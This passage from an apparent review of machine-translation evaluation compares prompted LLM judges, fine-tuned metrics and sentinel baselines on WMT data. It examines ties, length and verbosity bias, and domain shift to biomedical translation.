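$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}+\text{correctly predicted ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so its score of 0.429 means the annotators tied about 43% of the pairs. The candidate-only sentinel ranks above GEMBA-ESA and only 0.009 below MetricX without seeing the source, which suggests that seeing the source hardly matters.

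The third column changes that picture. Pairwise difference Pearson, or PDP, asks whether the evaluator also gets the size of each difference right. For two translations *i* and *j* of source *s*, it takes the difference between the evaluator's scores *F* and the difference between the human scores *H*, and correlates the two over all such pairs:

$$\text{PDP}=\operatorname{corr}\left(F_{si}-F_{sj},\;H_{si}-H_{sj}\right)$$

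Under PDP, the candidate-only sentinel scores well below GEMBA-ESA and the fine-tuned metrics. To find out why, Dilanni and Deutsch built an ideal detector for each MQM error category, which found every error of that category and no others. Detectors of heavily penalised errors tended to score higher under PDP. The rank correlation between a detector's PDP and the average penalty was 0.74, against 0.30 for the accuracy measure. Detectors of frequent errors tended to score higher under the accuracy measure. A candidate-only metric probably finds many small flaws in wording, which can reverse the order of two nearly equal translations but rarely carry a heavy penalty.

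The choice of measure also affects how human annotations rank. For English–German at WMT23, Dilanni and Deutsch treated two additional rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics. They ranked fifth and eighth under the accuracy measure but first and second under PDP.

On these data, the source contributes to agreement with annotators when large errors count for more than small ones. XCOMET-QE and MetricX agreed with annotators more closely than GEMBA-ESA did on all three measures, contrary to the score-pool view's prediction that prompted judges would stand out. Part of their lead may come from cues that the sentinel also uses, since it was trained on the same type of scores, and the table does not separate that part from better use of the source.

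Grouping translations by source stops rewarding a metric for recognising hard sources, but the metric may still let source difficulty affect its scores. In a test by Dilanni and Deutsch, adding the same random amount to all scores for a source lowered the pooled Pearson correlation but left the within-source measures unchanged. A metric with such shifts can rank translations of one source correctly and still mislead a user who applies one threshold to many sources. WMT (2026) has since added a task of this sort, in which evaluators must pick out segments that need no correction. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained evaluators also tend to follow the distribution of scores across languages, and so are likely to underrate translations into low-resource languages.

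### How ties lower a judge's agreement

Prompted judges often give several translations the same score, as GPT-4 did when it gave about 60% of translations a score of 95. At the segment level, these ties can hide information the judge has about translation quality. The invented scores below are for four translations of one source.

| Translation | Human score | Prompted judge | Continuous metric |
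|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 0.88 |
| B | 80 | 95 | 0.84 |
| C | 70 | 85 | 0.80 |
| D | 70 | 85 | 0.79 |

The judge and the continuous metric each get five of the six pairs right, and neither puts a pair in the wrong order. The judge misses A and B because it tied them, while the continuous metric misses C and D because it gave them different scores. WMT's accuracy measure then calibrates ties by finding a threshold below which a score difference counts as a tie. With a threshold of 0.01, the continuous metric gets all six pairs right, but no threshold can separate A from B for the judge.

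Ties matter much less at the system level, because averages can differ even when most individual scores do not. Suppose a judge scores two systems on 100 passages and gives both 95 on 70 of them. On another 20 it gives the first system 95 and the second 85, and on the last 10 it does the reverse. Although 70% of the pairs are tied, the averages are 94 and 93, so the judge still ranks the first system higher.

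*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a judge on answers to prompts. The judge had 20 possible scores but gave both answers the same one in 67% of pairs. When it scored four answers to pick the best, at least two tied for the top score 99% of the time. The judge could tell many equally scored answers apart when it compared them directly. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its success at picking the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%.

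Poor agreement at the segment level is therefore weak evidence that a judge uses the wrong information.

### WMT results in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 evaluation compared sentinels, fine-tuned metrics and prompted judges. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, measures how closely an evaluator agrees with the annotators on which of two systems is better and how statistically certain that ranking is. The segment-level measure is accuracy with calibrated ties.

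| Evaluator | Kind | Input | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge | source, candidate | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | prompted judge | source, candidate | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-V2 | prompted judge | source, candidate | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| COMET-22 | fine-tuned metric | source, candidate, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | fine-tuned metric | source, candidate | 0.681 | 0.524 |
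| CometKiwi-22 | fine-tuned metric | source, candidate | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | fine-tuned, restricted | candidate | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only sentinel | fine-tuned, restricted | source | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| chrF | character overlap | candidate, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |

At the segment level, GPT-4.1 scored slightly below a metric that isn't given the source, probably because of ties. The source-only sentinel scored 0.193, which implies that the annotators tied about 19% of the pairs. An evaluator that ordered every pair at random would get half of the other 81% right and score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored below that but was among the best at ranking systems, which would hardly be possible if it really judged single translations worse than chance.

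GEMBA-V2's result supports this explanation. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, but scores each segment ten times and combines the results, so it should produce fewer ties. It reached 0.533 at the segment level. Its prompt differs from the one the organisers used for GPT-4.1, which may account for some of the gain.

The change in how humans score translations probably hurt the judges' results as well. In 2024, annotators scored English–German translations under MQM, which gives many translations the same penalty, and 43% of the translation pairs tied. In 2025, annotators scored most language pairs on a slider from 0 to 100, and far fewer translations tied. A judge that often gives tied scores gets less credit for them with the slider.

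The system-level column is more informative about the source. The source-only sentinel gives all systems the same average, so an evaluator can score 0.509 without any information about the translations. CometKiwi scored barely above that and below the candidate-only sentinel, even though CometKiwi also receives the source. That sentinel was trained on more recent scores, so the comparison is not quite fair. COMET-22 scored well above both, and the strongest prompted judges scored higher still. When the organisers left out translation systems that might have been tuned to automatic metrics, the candidate-only sentinel rose to 0.684 and COMET-22 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.840.

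The contrast was sharper for English–Italian and English–Maasai, which had no reference translations. At the system level, GEMBA-V2 reached 0.764 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.725, while MetricX-25 reached 0.583, slightly below the candidate-only sentinel's 0.593. One of the best fine-tuned metrics therefore ranked systems no better than a metric with no access to the source. The score-pool view predicts this result, but two language pairs are a small sample, and MetricX-25 did beat the sentinel on single segments, by 0.514 to 0.492.

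However, prompted models did not score well simply because they had not been fine-tuned. On the 14 pairs with references, a prompted Mistral 7B reached 0.527 at the system level and AyaExpanse 8B reached 0.576, about the same as the candidate-only sentinel. Llama 3.1 8B did better, at 0.663, but still worse than COMET-22. The large models' advantage over fine-tuned metrics must therefore come in large part from their general ability, in line with the coverage view.

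The UvA-MT entry partly tests the idea that judges merely reward likely text. It used no human scores and rated each translation by the average likelihood that a version of Gemma 3 12B gave to its words. It reached only 0.466 at the system level, so likelihood alone, at least from this model, could not have produced the results of GPT-4.1 or Claude 4. A preference for likely text could still distort their scores in particular cases.

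The chrF metric counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference and does not assess meaning. It nevertheless beat COMET-22, MetricX-25 and all 12 general models at the segment level. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and suggested several possible causes, including harder sources, longer segments and a wider range of languages.

#### The 2026 evaluation

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reprints official results for the eight language pairs that WMT prioritized in 2026. PDP replaced the accuracy measure at the segment level.

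| Evaluator | Input | System level | Segment level (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | source, candidate | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | source, candidate | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | source, candidate | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | source, candidate, reference | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | not stated | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | source, candidate | 0.724 | 0.426 |
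| chrF | candidate, reference | 0.890 | 0.601 |

The best prompted judges now lead at both levels, and they beat COMET-22 by a large margin at the segment level. The new measure probably helped, since it penalises ties between nearly equal translations less. But the models were also newer, and the human scores came from a different procedure in which, according to WMT, annotators saw three translations at once. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

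The references may have hurt some metrics' performance, because in 2026 they came from people correcting machine translations or from automatic selection, rather than from people translating from scratch. That can't explain CometKiwi's result, because it uses no reference. Age is a more serious complication, since COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 date from 2022 and the leading judges were current models. The reprinted results include no recent fine-tuned metric comparable to MetricX-25, nor any sentinel. They therefore show that current judges agree well with annotators, but not how well a metric with only partial information would have agreed with them on the same data.

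Gemba-poly, which was built on an older open model, scored below COMET-22 on single segments, again showing that the model matters as well as the method.

Repeatable scores are also poor evidence of sound judgment. *Hy-MT3* introduces a judge called TransRubric, which checks translations against a list of error types. The Hunyuan team had it score 651 translations ten times each, and ten annotators who had majored in English each scored them once. The scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points across TransRubric's runs and 15.6 across the annotators, but a metric that only counted words would have a standard deviation of zero. The team's other test is more useful. TransRubric chose the better of two translations in 59.9% of cases, while the annotators averaged 54.7%. The choices were checked against the annotators' own scores after experts had revised them, which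 if anything favoured the annotators. The result also weakens the assumption Dilanni and Deutsch relied on, that people should do better than automatic evaluators.

### Tests that separate fluency from meaning

A more direct approach is to give evaluators translations for which a suspected shortcut leads to the wrong score. WMT collects such examples in challenge sets. Researchers write cases they expect evaluators to get wrong, teams run their evaluators on them, and the researchers analyze the scores. For example, an evaluator that relies on fluency will overrate a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

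According to Lavie and colleagues, the 2025 challenge sets showed that automatic evaluators remain susceptible to fluent but irrelevant content. This confirms that the shortcut exists outside the sentinels, but because they report it for evaluators in general, we can't tell whether it affects prompted judges, fine-tuned metrics or both.

A similar test arose by accident when some translation systems produced the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic, or a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if an annotator gave it less than 10 out of 100. For each evaluator, they chose the score threshold that best identified these translations. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of catastrophic translations that the evaluator flagged with the share of flagged translations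 that were catastrophic.

| Evaluator | English–Serbian | English–Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 61% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 55% | 58% |
| MetricX-25-QE | 51% | 45% |
| COMET-22 | 42% | 30% |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 32% | 54% |
| GEMBA-V2 | 29% | 25% |
| Source-only sentinel | 8% | 18% |

A Serbian translation in Latin letters can be fluent and faithful, so an evaluator must know which script the user wanted. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were much better at catching the wrong script than the fine-tuned metrics. Mixed languages are visible in the translation itself, and for Bhojpuri even the sentinel, which sees only the translation, beat GPT-4.1. Prompted judges also varied widely. GEMBA-V2 agreed well with annotators overall but did worse than every fine-tuned metric in the table for both languages. These are special kinds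 of failure, and all the figures somewhat overstate performance because each evaluator's threshold was chosen to give its best result on the same data. But they show that an evaluator's rank in the main results is a poor guide to whether it notices a particular error.

Scores may also depend on resemblance to the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which annotators ranked the reference above every system with pairs in which it ranked fairly low. A metric that mainly measures resemblance to the reference should do worse in the second group. chrF's system-level agreement was 0.152 lower there, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. GPT-4.1's was 0.030 lower even though it had no reference. COMET-22 does not seem to depend heavily on resemblance to the reference, at least in this small comparison of five language pairs with three.

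Developers can also build a check for missing or unrelated content into the evaluator. SEGALE-QE, which extends MetricX to long texts, first matches each sentence of the translation with a sentence of the source. Any sentence without a match gets 25, the worst possible score, however fluent it is, and the metric scores the rest as usual. This design addresses one shortcut, but in 2025 SEGALE-QE agreed with annotators slightly less than MetricX-25-QE did, reaching 0.654 at the system level and 0.509 at the segment level. Ordinary test data may contain too few unmatched sentences for the check to improve agreement.

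An evaluator can read the source and still use it badly. Kim and colleagues ran FACET on the WMT26 translations before the human scores came out. In Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, it ranked human-corrected machine translations first and translations that people had written from scratch fifteenth. The corrected translations may simply be more polished. Kim and colleagues also suggest that a prompted judge may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source and mark down freer ones. That would also be a shortcut, but a candidate-only sentinel could not reveal it because the shortcut depends on seeing the source.

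## Length as a test case

Length is the easiest of the suspected shortcuts to test, because researchers can change it while keeping a translation's quality the same. Zhang and colleagues did this in two experiments on quality estimation, where evaluators see no reference. Bias here has its usual statistical meaning. For *N* passages of *k* segments each, it is the average difference between the error penalty that an evaluator predicts, $\hat\theta$, and the true penalty, $\theta$:

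$$\text{bias}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat\theta_{i,k}-\theta_{i,k}\right)$$

An evaluator that is too strict by the same amount at every length can still compare short and long passages fairly. It has a length bias if that amount changes with *k*.

### Joining error-free segments

For the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues joined segments from error-free translations. The shortest passage contained only the first segment, the next contained the first two, and so on up to five. The true penalty is zero at every length, so an unbiased evaluator should give all five passages the same score.

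All six evaluators in the experiment gave lower scores as the passages got longer. The table shows the smallest and largest drops for five of them, on a 100-point scale.

| Evaluator | Kind | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | fine-tuned metric | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| CometKiwi | fine-tuned metric | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned | fine-tuned metric | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 1.8 | 8.6 |
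| Qwen3-8B | prompted judge | 5.4 | 13.5 |

MQM penalties run from 0 to 25, so a minor error lowers a score by 4 points on this scale. Qwen3-8B's largest drop therefore equals the penalty for 3.4 minor errors that do not exist, or nearly one for each of the four added segments.

Both kinds of evaluator showed a length effect, and the largest was in a prompted judge, contrary to the score-pool view. The fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 had the smallest maximum drop, but the evaluators were built on base models that were not equivalent, so it is hard to attribute this result to fine-tuning.

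Scores can fall as passages get longer even if the evaluator does not use length as a cue. Like GEMBA-MQM, the few-shot judges in these experiments list errors. If such a judge wrongly flags something in every second segment, a passage of five segments will collect about five times as many false alarms as a single segment. Under the definition used by Zhou and colleagues, this repeated mistake would be error rather than bias, though the user would still see long passages marked down.

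The effect of length on scores matters when developers use a fixed threshold to filter translations. In a check on 472 documents, MetricX-24 gave the first five segments together a lower score than the first segment alone in 80% of cases, ranging from 69% for Arabic to 91% for Japanese. A filter based on these scores would tend to discard longer passages.

Giving MetricX-24 a reference reduced the penalty but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reference indicates how long a good translation should be.

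### Equally good translations of different lengths

The second experiment avoids the problem of accumulating false alarms by keeping the content fixed. Zhang and colleagues prepared pairs of translations of the same source, one shorter than the other. Two professional annotators for each language pair saw the source and both versions, without labels for which was shorter. The researchers kept a translation pair only if both annotators independently judged the versions equal in quality. This left 1,759 pairs, covering translation between English and ten other languages in both directions.

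The measure is the share of pairs in which the evaluator scores the shorter version higher, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{preference for shorter}=\frac{\text{wins for the shorter version}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An evaluator without a length preference should score about 50%.

| Evaluator | Kind | Usable pairs | Ties | Preference for shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | fine-tuned metric | 1,759 | 0.0% | 55.3% |
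| MetricX-24 | fine-tuned metric | 1,759 | 0.5% | 54.2% |
| xCOMET-XL | fine-tuned metric | 1,759 | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompted judge | 731 | 14.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted judge | 940 | 18.2% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted judge | 1,759 | 11.7% | 41.5% |

With 1,759 pairs, an unbiased evaluator's result would usually fall within about 2.3 points of 50%. All three fine-tuned metrics fall outside that range on the short side, and Gemini 2.5 Flash falls much further outside it on the long side. This distinction between the two kinds of evaluator is absent from the first version of the paper.

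The preference also varied by language and translation direction. MetricX-24's average reached 56.4% for translations out of English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to 40.6% in one direction. The most striking pattern was in translations from Korean into English, where CometKiwi chose the shorter version in 55% of pairs when the lengths differed by up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments), but in 92% when they differed by 20 to 40. The second group had only 25 pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, an average near 50% can hide a strong preference in particular cases.

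Some languages need more words than others, which might explain a metric's preference for a certain length. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the preference matched how much longer or shorter than the source text each language usually runs, and found no consistent relationship.

The two small judges come closest to the neutrality that the score-pool view predicts. However, their output was often unusable, especially for long candidates. Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid list of errors for only 58% of candidates and Qwen3-8B for about 69%. Failures were no more common for the longer version of a pair than for the shorter one, so they probably did not bias the result, but the longest texts are underrepresented. Qwen3-8B also had the largest drop in the first experiment, so a judge that is neutral between two wordings of the same content can evidently still mark down a passage with more content.

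Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the own-shortcuts view better. Its length preference runs in the opposite direction to that of the fine-tuned metrics, and it is about twice as far from 50% as MetricX-24.

### Why MetricX-24 marks down long passages

To find the source of MetricX-24's penalty, Zhang and colleagues joined segments from WMT's MQM data into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and examined the annotators' scores for each size. The share of error-free blocks fell as the blocks grew, as expected, since a block is error-free only if every segment in it is. If half of all segments are error-free and errors occur independently across segments, only about 3% of five-segment blocks will be error-free.

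MetricX-24 also gave fewer perfect scores to longer blocks. Its training data contained few long, error-free examples, so it had learned to treat length itself as a sign of errors.

The table compares the three public versions of MetricX-24, which differ in size but learned from the same data.

| MetricX-24 version | Preference for shorter, out of English | Preference for shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|
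| Large | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| XL | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| XXL | 54.7% | 51.1% |

The preference for short wordings did not shrink with model size. The apparent increase is small enough to be chance, and the preference grew in some languages and shrank in others. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on the pairs of equal quality, not on the joined error-free segments, so it is weaker evidence about the penalty for long passages than about the preference for short wordings.

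Their more direct test was to retrain the metric to predict error density, the penalty divided by the length *l*:

$$\text{density}=\frac{\hat\theta}{l}$$

For example, a penalty of 2 on a 100-token passage and a penalty of 10 on a 500-token passage both give a density of 0.02. In the human annotations, density barely changes with length, so the metric can no longer reduce its training error by predicting lower quality for longer passages. After training, a program multiplies the predicted density by the passage's length to recover an ordinary penalty.

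The new version's scores fell much less than the original's as error-free passages grew beyond three segments. Its agreement with annotators stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original's. System-level accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.8% on single sentences and fell from 85.9% to 84.7% on blocks of up to 2,000 tokens. Developers relying on ordinary evaluation data would therefore have had almost no reason to prefer the less biased version.

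The result favours the coverage view, although the shortcut did come from a pool of human scores, as the score-pool view holds. It does not explain why prompted judges mark down the same passages. No one has identified the cause, and the judges' training data are not available for the kind of analysis that Zhang and colleagues did on WMT's. The judges may have learned from other text that long passages contain more errors, or they may raise false alarms at a steady rate, which would add up over a long passage.

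### Missed errors in long documents

Long inputs can also lead a judge to find too few errors. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) used real system translations from WMT24 in which professionals had marked the errors. They gave judges the same material as single segments (averaging 103 tokens, counting source and translation), whole documents (507 tokens) and random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens).

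With a version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt, the judges listed fewer errors per document when they received more text at once. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system ranking also became less accurate. Domhan and Zhu suspect that the judges have learned to write short replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies averaged about 300 tokens when it annotated whole documents, but totaled about 1,000 tokens per document when it annotated the same documents segment by segment. In a large collection of ordinary chat conversations, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens.

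If this explanation is right, the weakness comes from the models' earlier training, which would fit the own-shortcuts view. Adding five worked examples of matching length to the prompt hardly helped. Showing the judge the whole document but asking it to assess one sentence at a time helped more. The table gives the share of system pairs that two open models ranked correctly.

| Judge | Method | Whole documents | Groups of five |
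|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | entire text at once | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | one sentence at a time | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | entire text at once | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | one sentence at a time | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Because this method asks about sentences in the translation, it cannot penalise a source sentence that the translation leaves out entirely.

Domhan and Zhu also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 human-annotated examples of all three lengths. Training on these human assessments reduced the length problem that the prompted model had. The number of errors the model found became more consistent across lengths, and its ranking accuracy stayed high. The improvement extended to English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese, which were not in the training data.

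These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose judges found too many errors in longer passages, because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose that a judge lists one error in each of five segments when it reads them separately, but only three in total when it reads them together. Zhang and colleagues would compare the three errors in the joined passage with the one in its first segment, and find a lower score for the longer text. Domhan and Zhu would compare the same three errors with the five from the separate readings, and find two missing. The judge's total rises with length, but more slowly than the amount of text.

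The two studies also used different texts. Zhang and colleagues used error-free passages of fewer than 500 tokens, so every error a judge listed was a false alarm. Domhan and Zhu used much longer inputs and translations with real errors, many of which a judge could miss. A judge that both raises false alarms and misses real errors in long texts would underrate long, flawless translations and overrate long, poor ones. This would narrow the gap between the scores of good and bad systems, which may be one reason the rankings became less accurate.

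### Padding in chat answers

Most research on length outside translation concerns chat assistants, where the usual worry is *verbosity bias*, an evaluator's preference for a longer answer that is no better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that several studies had found this bias in GPT-4 by 2024. One of the studies it describes argued that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information, in which case part of the apparent bias would be a reasonable judgment.

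Studies from 2026 disagree about how much prompted judges still favor longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 prompted judges on MT-Bench, a standard collection of chat answers that people have compared in pairs. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge, and they concluded that verbosity bias had become small under their prompt.

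*Judging the Judges* measured the same tendency with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. All five of its judges also appear in the larger study.

| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Preference for the expanded answer |
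|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The two columns use different scales, but they show that judges with near-zero correlations with length on ordinary pairs can still strongly prefer an expanded answer. MT-Bench does not hold quality fixed, so a preference for length could cancel out if the longer answers in some pairs were worse. The near-zero correlations are also odd, because longer answers often contain more useful material and even a sound judge might choose them somewhat more often. Norman and colleagues also turned off the reasoning that some models normally do before answering, and they warn against applying their result to other prompts.

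The controlled pairs are better suited to finding a shortcut, but 50 pairs are too few to establish the slight preferences of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. All five judges preferred a complete answer to one missing its ending in 88% to 100% of cases. Three of the judges therefore reward extra length when it doesn't matter, even though they can detect when it does.

Padding probably influences judges most when the difference in quality is hard to see. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in one of two answers, then padded the faulty answer to about twice its length. A judge passed only if it chose the correct answer both before and after the padding. On the full set of 2,092 pairs, most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most of the study's tests. On 245 difficult pairs, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 74 percentage points higher than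 the worst on the length test. This set included only pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, which exaggerates the spread. A judge could also fail by missing the error before any padding was added.

Results for judges of other media are similar. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found them more vulnerable to wordy versions of an answer than to changes in answer order. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, language-model judges favoured longer responses by 17.3%, but people also favoured them by 12.9%, so most of the judges' preference matched a human one.

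### Length bias in reward models

Reward models are the closest equivalent of fine-tuned metrics in chat evaluation, because developers train them on people's choices between answers. They have a long record of length bias. Work from 2023 found that standard reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text did not help. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also cites Singhal and colleagues, who reported correlations between an answer's length and people's choices in preference datasets.

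The problem persists in recent models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward in a standard reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. These figures are far higher than those Norman and colleagues found for prompted judges, but they do not measure the same thing. Because a reward model scores each answer separately, a correlation could arise without any shortcut if requests that call for long answers also tend to get good ones.

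The bias becomes a practical problem when developers train a chat model to earn high rewards. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), such training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that adjusts the reward for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so better answers evidently did not require the extra length.

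Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most useful comparison, because they tested both kinds of evaluator on the same pairs of answers and asked people to judge those pairs too. They took 100 questions from real chat users and had GPT-4o lengthen an answer to each. GPT-4o then shortened the long version, so that both answers in the final pair had been rewritten. Three people voted on each pair.

People preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of cases, while four reward models chose it in 60.1% on average. Three prompted judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also departed significantly from the human votes. Of the five features studied, the prompted judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and the reward models on vagueness and jargon.

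The training data do not fully explain why the reward models prefer longer answers. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the relation between length and human choices was about the same as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually chose the shorter answer. The study of the standard reward model also found a length bias, although the training data contained no explicit preference for length. Under the score-pool view, we would expect the human choices themselves to show a clear preference for longer answers. The bias may instead come from the backbone, the training method or other features that accompany length.

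Further training can reduce the bias toward longer answers, whatever its origin. Bharadwaj and colleagues created 1,000 new examples in which the better answer was paired with a lengthened version of the worse one. After training on them, the reward models chose the longer answer about 15 percentage points less often. Their disagreement with individual human verdicts fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error, so it is not clear that the training made them better at recognising which answer people preferred.

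## Unfamiliar domains and tasks

A test on an unfamiliar kind of text can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, which a length test cannot. Marking down sentences full of names may help a metric agree with annotators on news but not on medical abstracts, where the terminology may be what makes sentences difficult. If the score-pool view is right, fine-tuned metrics should therefore lose more agreement with annotators than prompted judges do when the texts change.

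However, a drop in agreement can have other causes. The evaluator may misjudge unfamiliar vocabulary, which is an error rather than a shortcut. The new translations may be closer in quality and so harder to rank, or the annotators may disagree more often. A shortcut can also keep working in the new domain. If long sentences are hard to translate in medicine as well as in news, a metric that scores them lower will not lose agreement by doing so.

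### Biomedical translation

In 2024, Zouhar and colleagues tested fine-tuned metrics on translations of medical abstracts that 21 teams had submitted to WMT. Linguists with medical experience wrote new references and marked errors using the MQM scheme, producing about 25,000 annotated segments in 11 language pairs. The metrics had been trained mainly on earlier WMT annotations, many of which were of news translations.

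The new data differed from WMT's in more than vocabulary. Annotators found no errors in 72% of the biomedical segments, against 45% of the WMT ones, but the segments with errors had a larger average penalty (7.6 against 4.1). Because such differences affect Kendall's tau, the researchers did not compare tau directly across domains. They measured each metric's gain over three surface metrics, BLEU, chrF and TER, which compare the words or characters of the candidate and the reference and have no parameters fitted to a domain:

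$$\text{gain}=\tau_{\text{metric}}-\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tau_{\text{BLEU}}+\tau_{\text{chrF}}+\tau_{\text{TER}}\right)$$

The surface metrics averaged 0.142 on WMT data and 0.168 on biomedical data. The table shows the resulting gains for some metrics. BERTScore measures the similarity between the word vectors of the candidate and the reference, without training on human scores.

| Metric | Kind | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Gain, WMT | Gain, biomedical |
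|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-MQM (2021) | fine-tuned | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET-DA (2021) | fine-tuned | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| UniTE | fine-tuned | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.159 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT | fine-tuned | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| BERTScore | pre-trained only | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| GEMBA, with reference | prompted | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |
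| GEMBA, without reference | prompted | 0.222 | 0.173 | 0.080 | 0.005 |

COMET-MQM and UniTE lost about half of their advantage over the surface metrics, while BERTScore kept most of its smaller one.

Two further experiments point to fine-tuning as the cause. COMET and BERTScore can both be built on XLM-RoBERTa, so Zouhar and colleagues trained this model further on ordinary text from each domain and rebuilt both metrics on it. BERTScore improved and COMET did not, which suggests that the model's knowledge of medical language was not limiting COMET. The researchers also added biomedical annotations to COMET's training data, which raised its tau on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgments and to 0.328 with 6,000. COMET's design can therefore handle the domain, and its weakness came from its fine-tuning data.

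This fits the score-pool view's account of where the problem arises and the coverage view's account of how to fix it, but it does not show that COMET learned a shortcut. COMET may have relied on features that only helped on news, or it may have had no examples of how annotators penalise medical errors. COMET and BERTScore also differ in how they turn the backbone's vectors into scores, so training on human scores is not the only difference between them.

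COMET was not a good biomedical metric even before further tuning. Its biomedical tau was 0.282 after one pass through the direct assessments, and eight more passes through WMT's MQM scores lowered it only to 0.270.

Two other results complicate the case against fine-tuning. First, the prompted metrics also had a very large gap between the domains. GEMBA with a reference lost its entire advantage over the surface metrics. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, since every metric has the same one. GEMBA's tau fell by 0.121 with a reference and 0.049 without one, against an average fall of 0.067 for the seven fine-tuned metrics. The score-pool view predicts a smaller fall for prompted judges. Zouhar and colleagues did not try to explain GEMBA's result, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what the underlying model had been trained on. The model, which they labelled "DAV3",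 was probably text-davinci-003, which is older than GPT-4, so weak medical knowledge is one possible cause.

COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text. COMET-DA's tau of 0.284 was higher than that of any surface, pre-trained or prompted metric, so someone choosing a metric for medical translations in 2024 would have had no reason to prefer GEMBA. A fine-tuned metric can lose more accuracy than others in a new domain and still be the most accurate there, because some of what it learned about quality carries over.

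The study covers one domain and measures only segment-level agreement. The surface metrics are also a less stable baseline than the method assumes, since on biomedical text BLEU's tau rose from 0.134 to 0.213 while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100.

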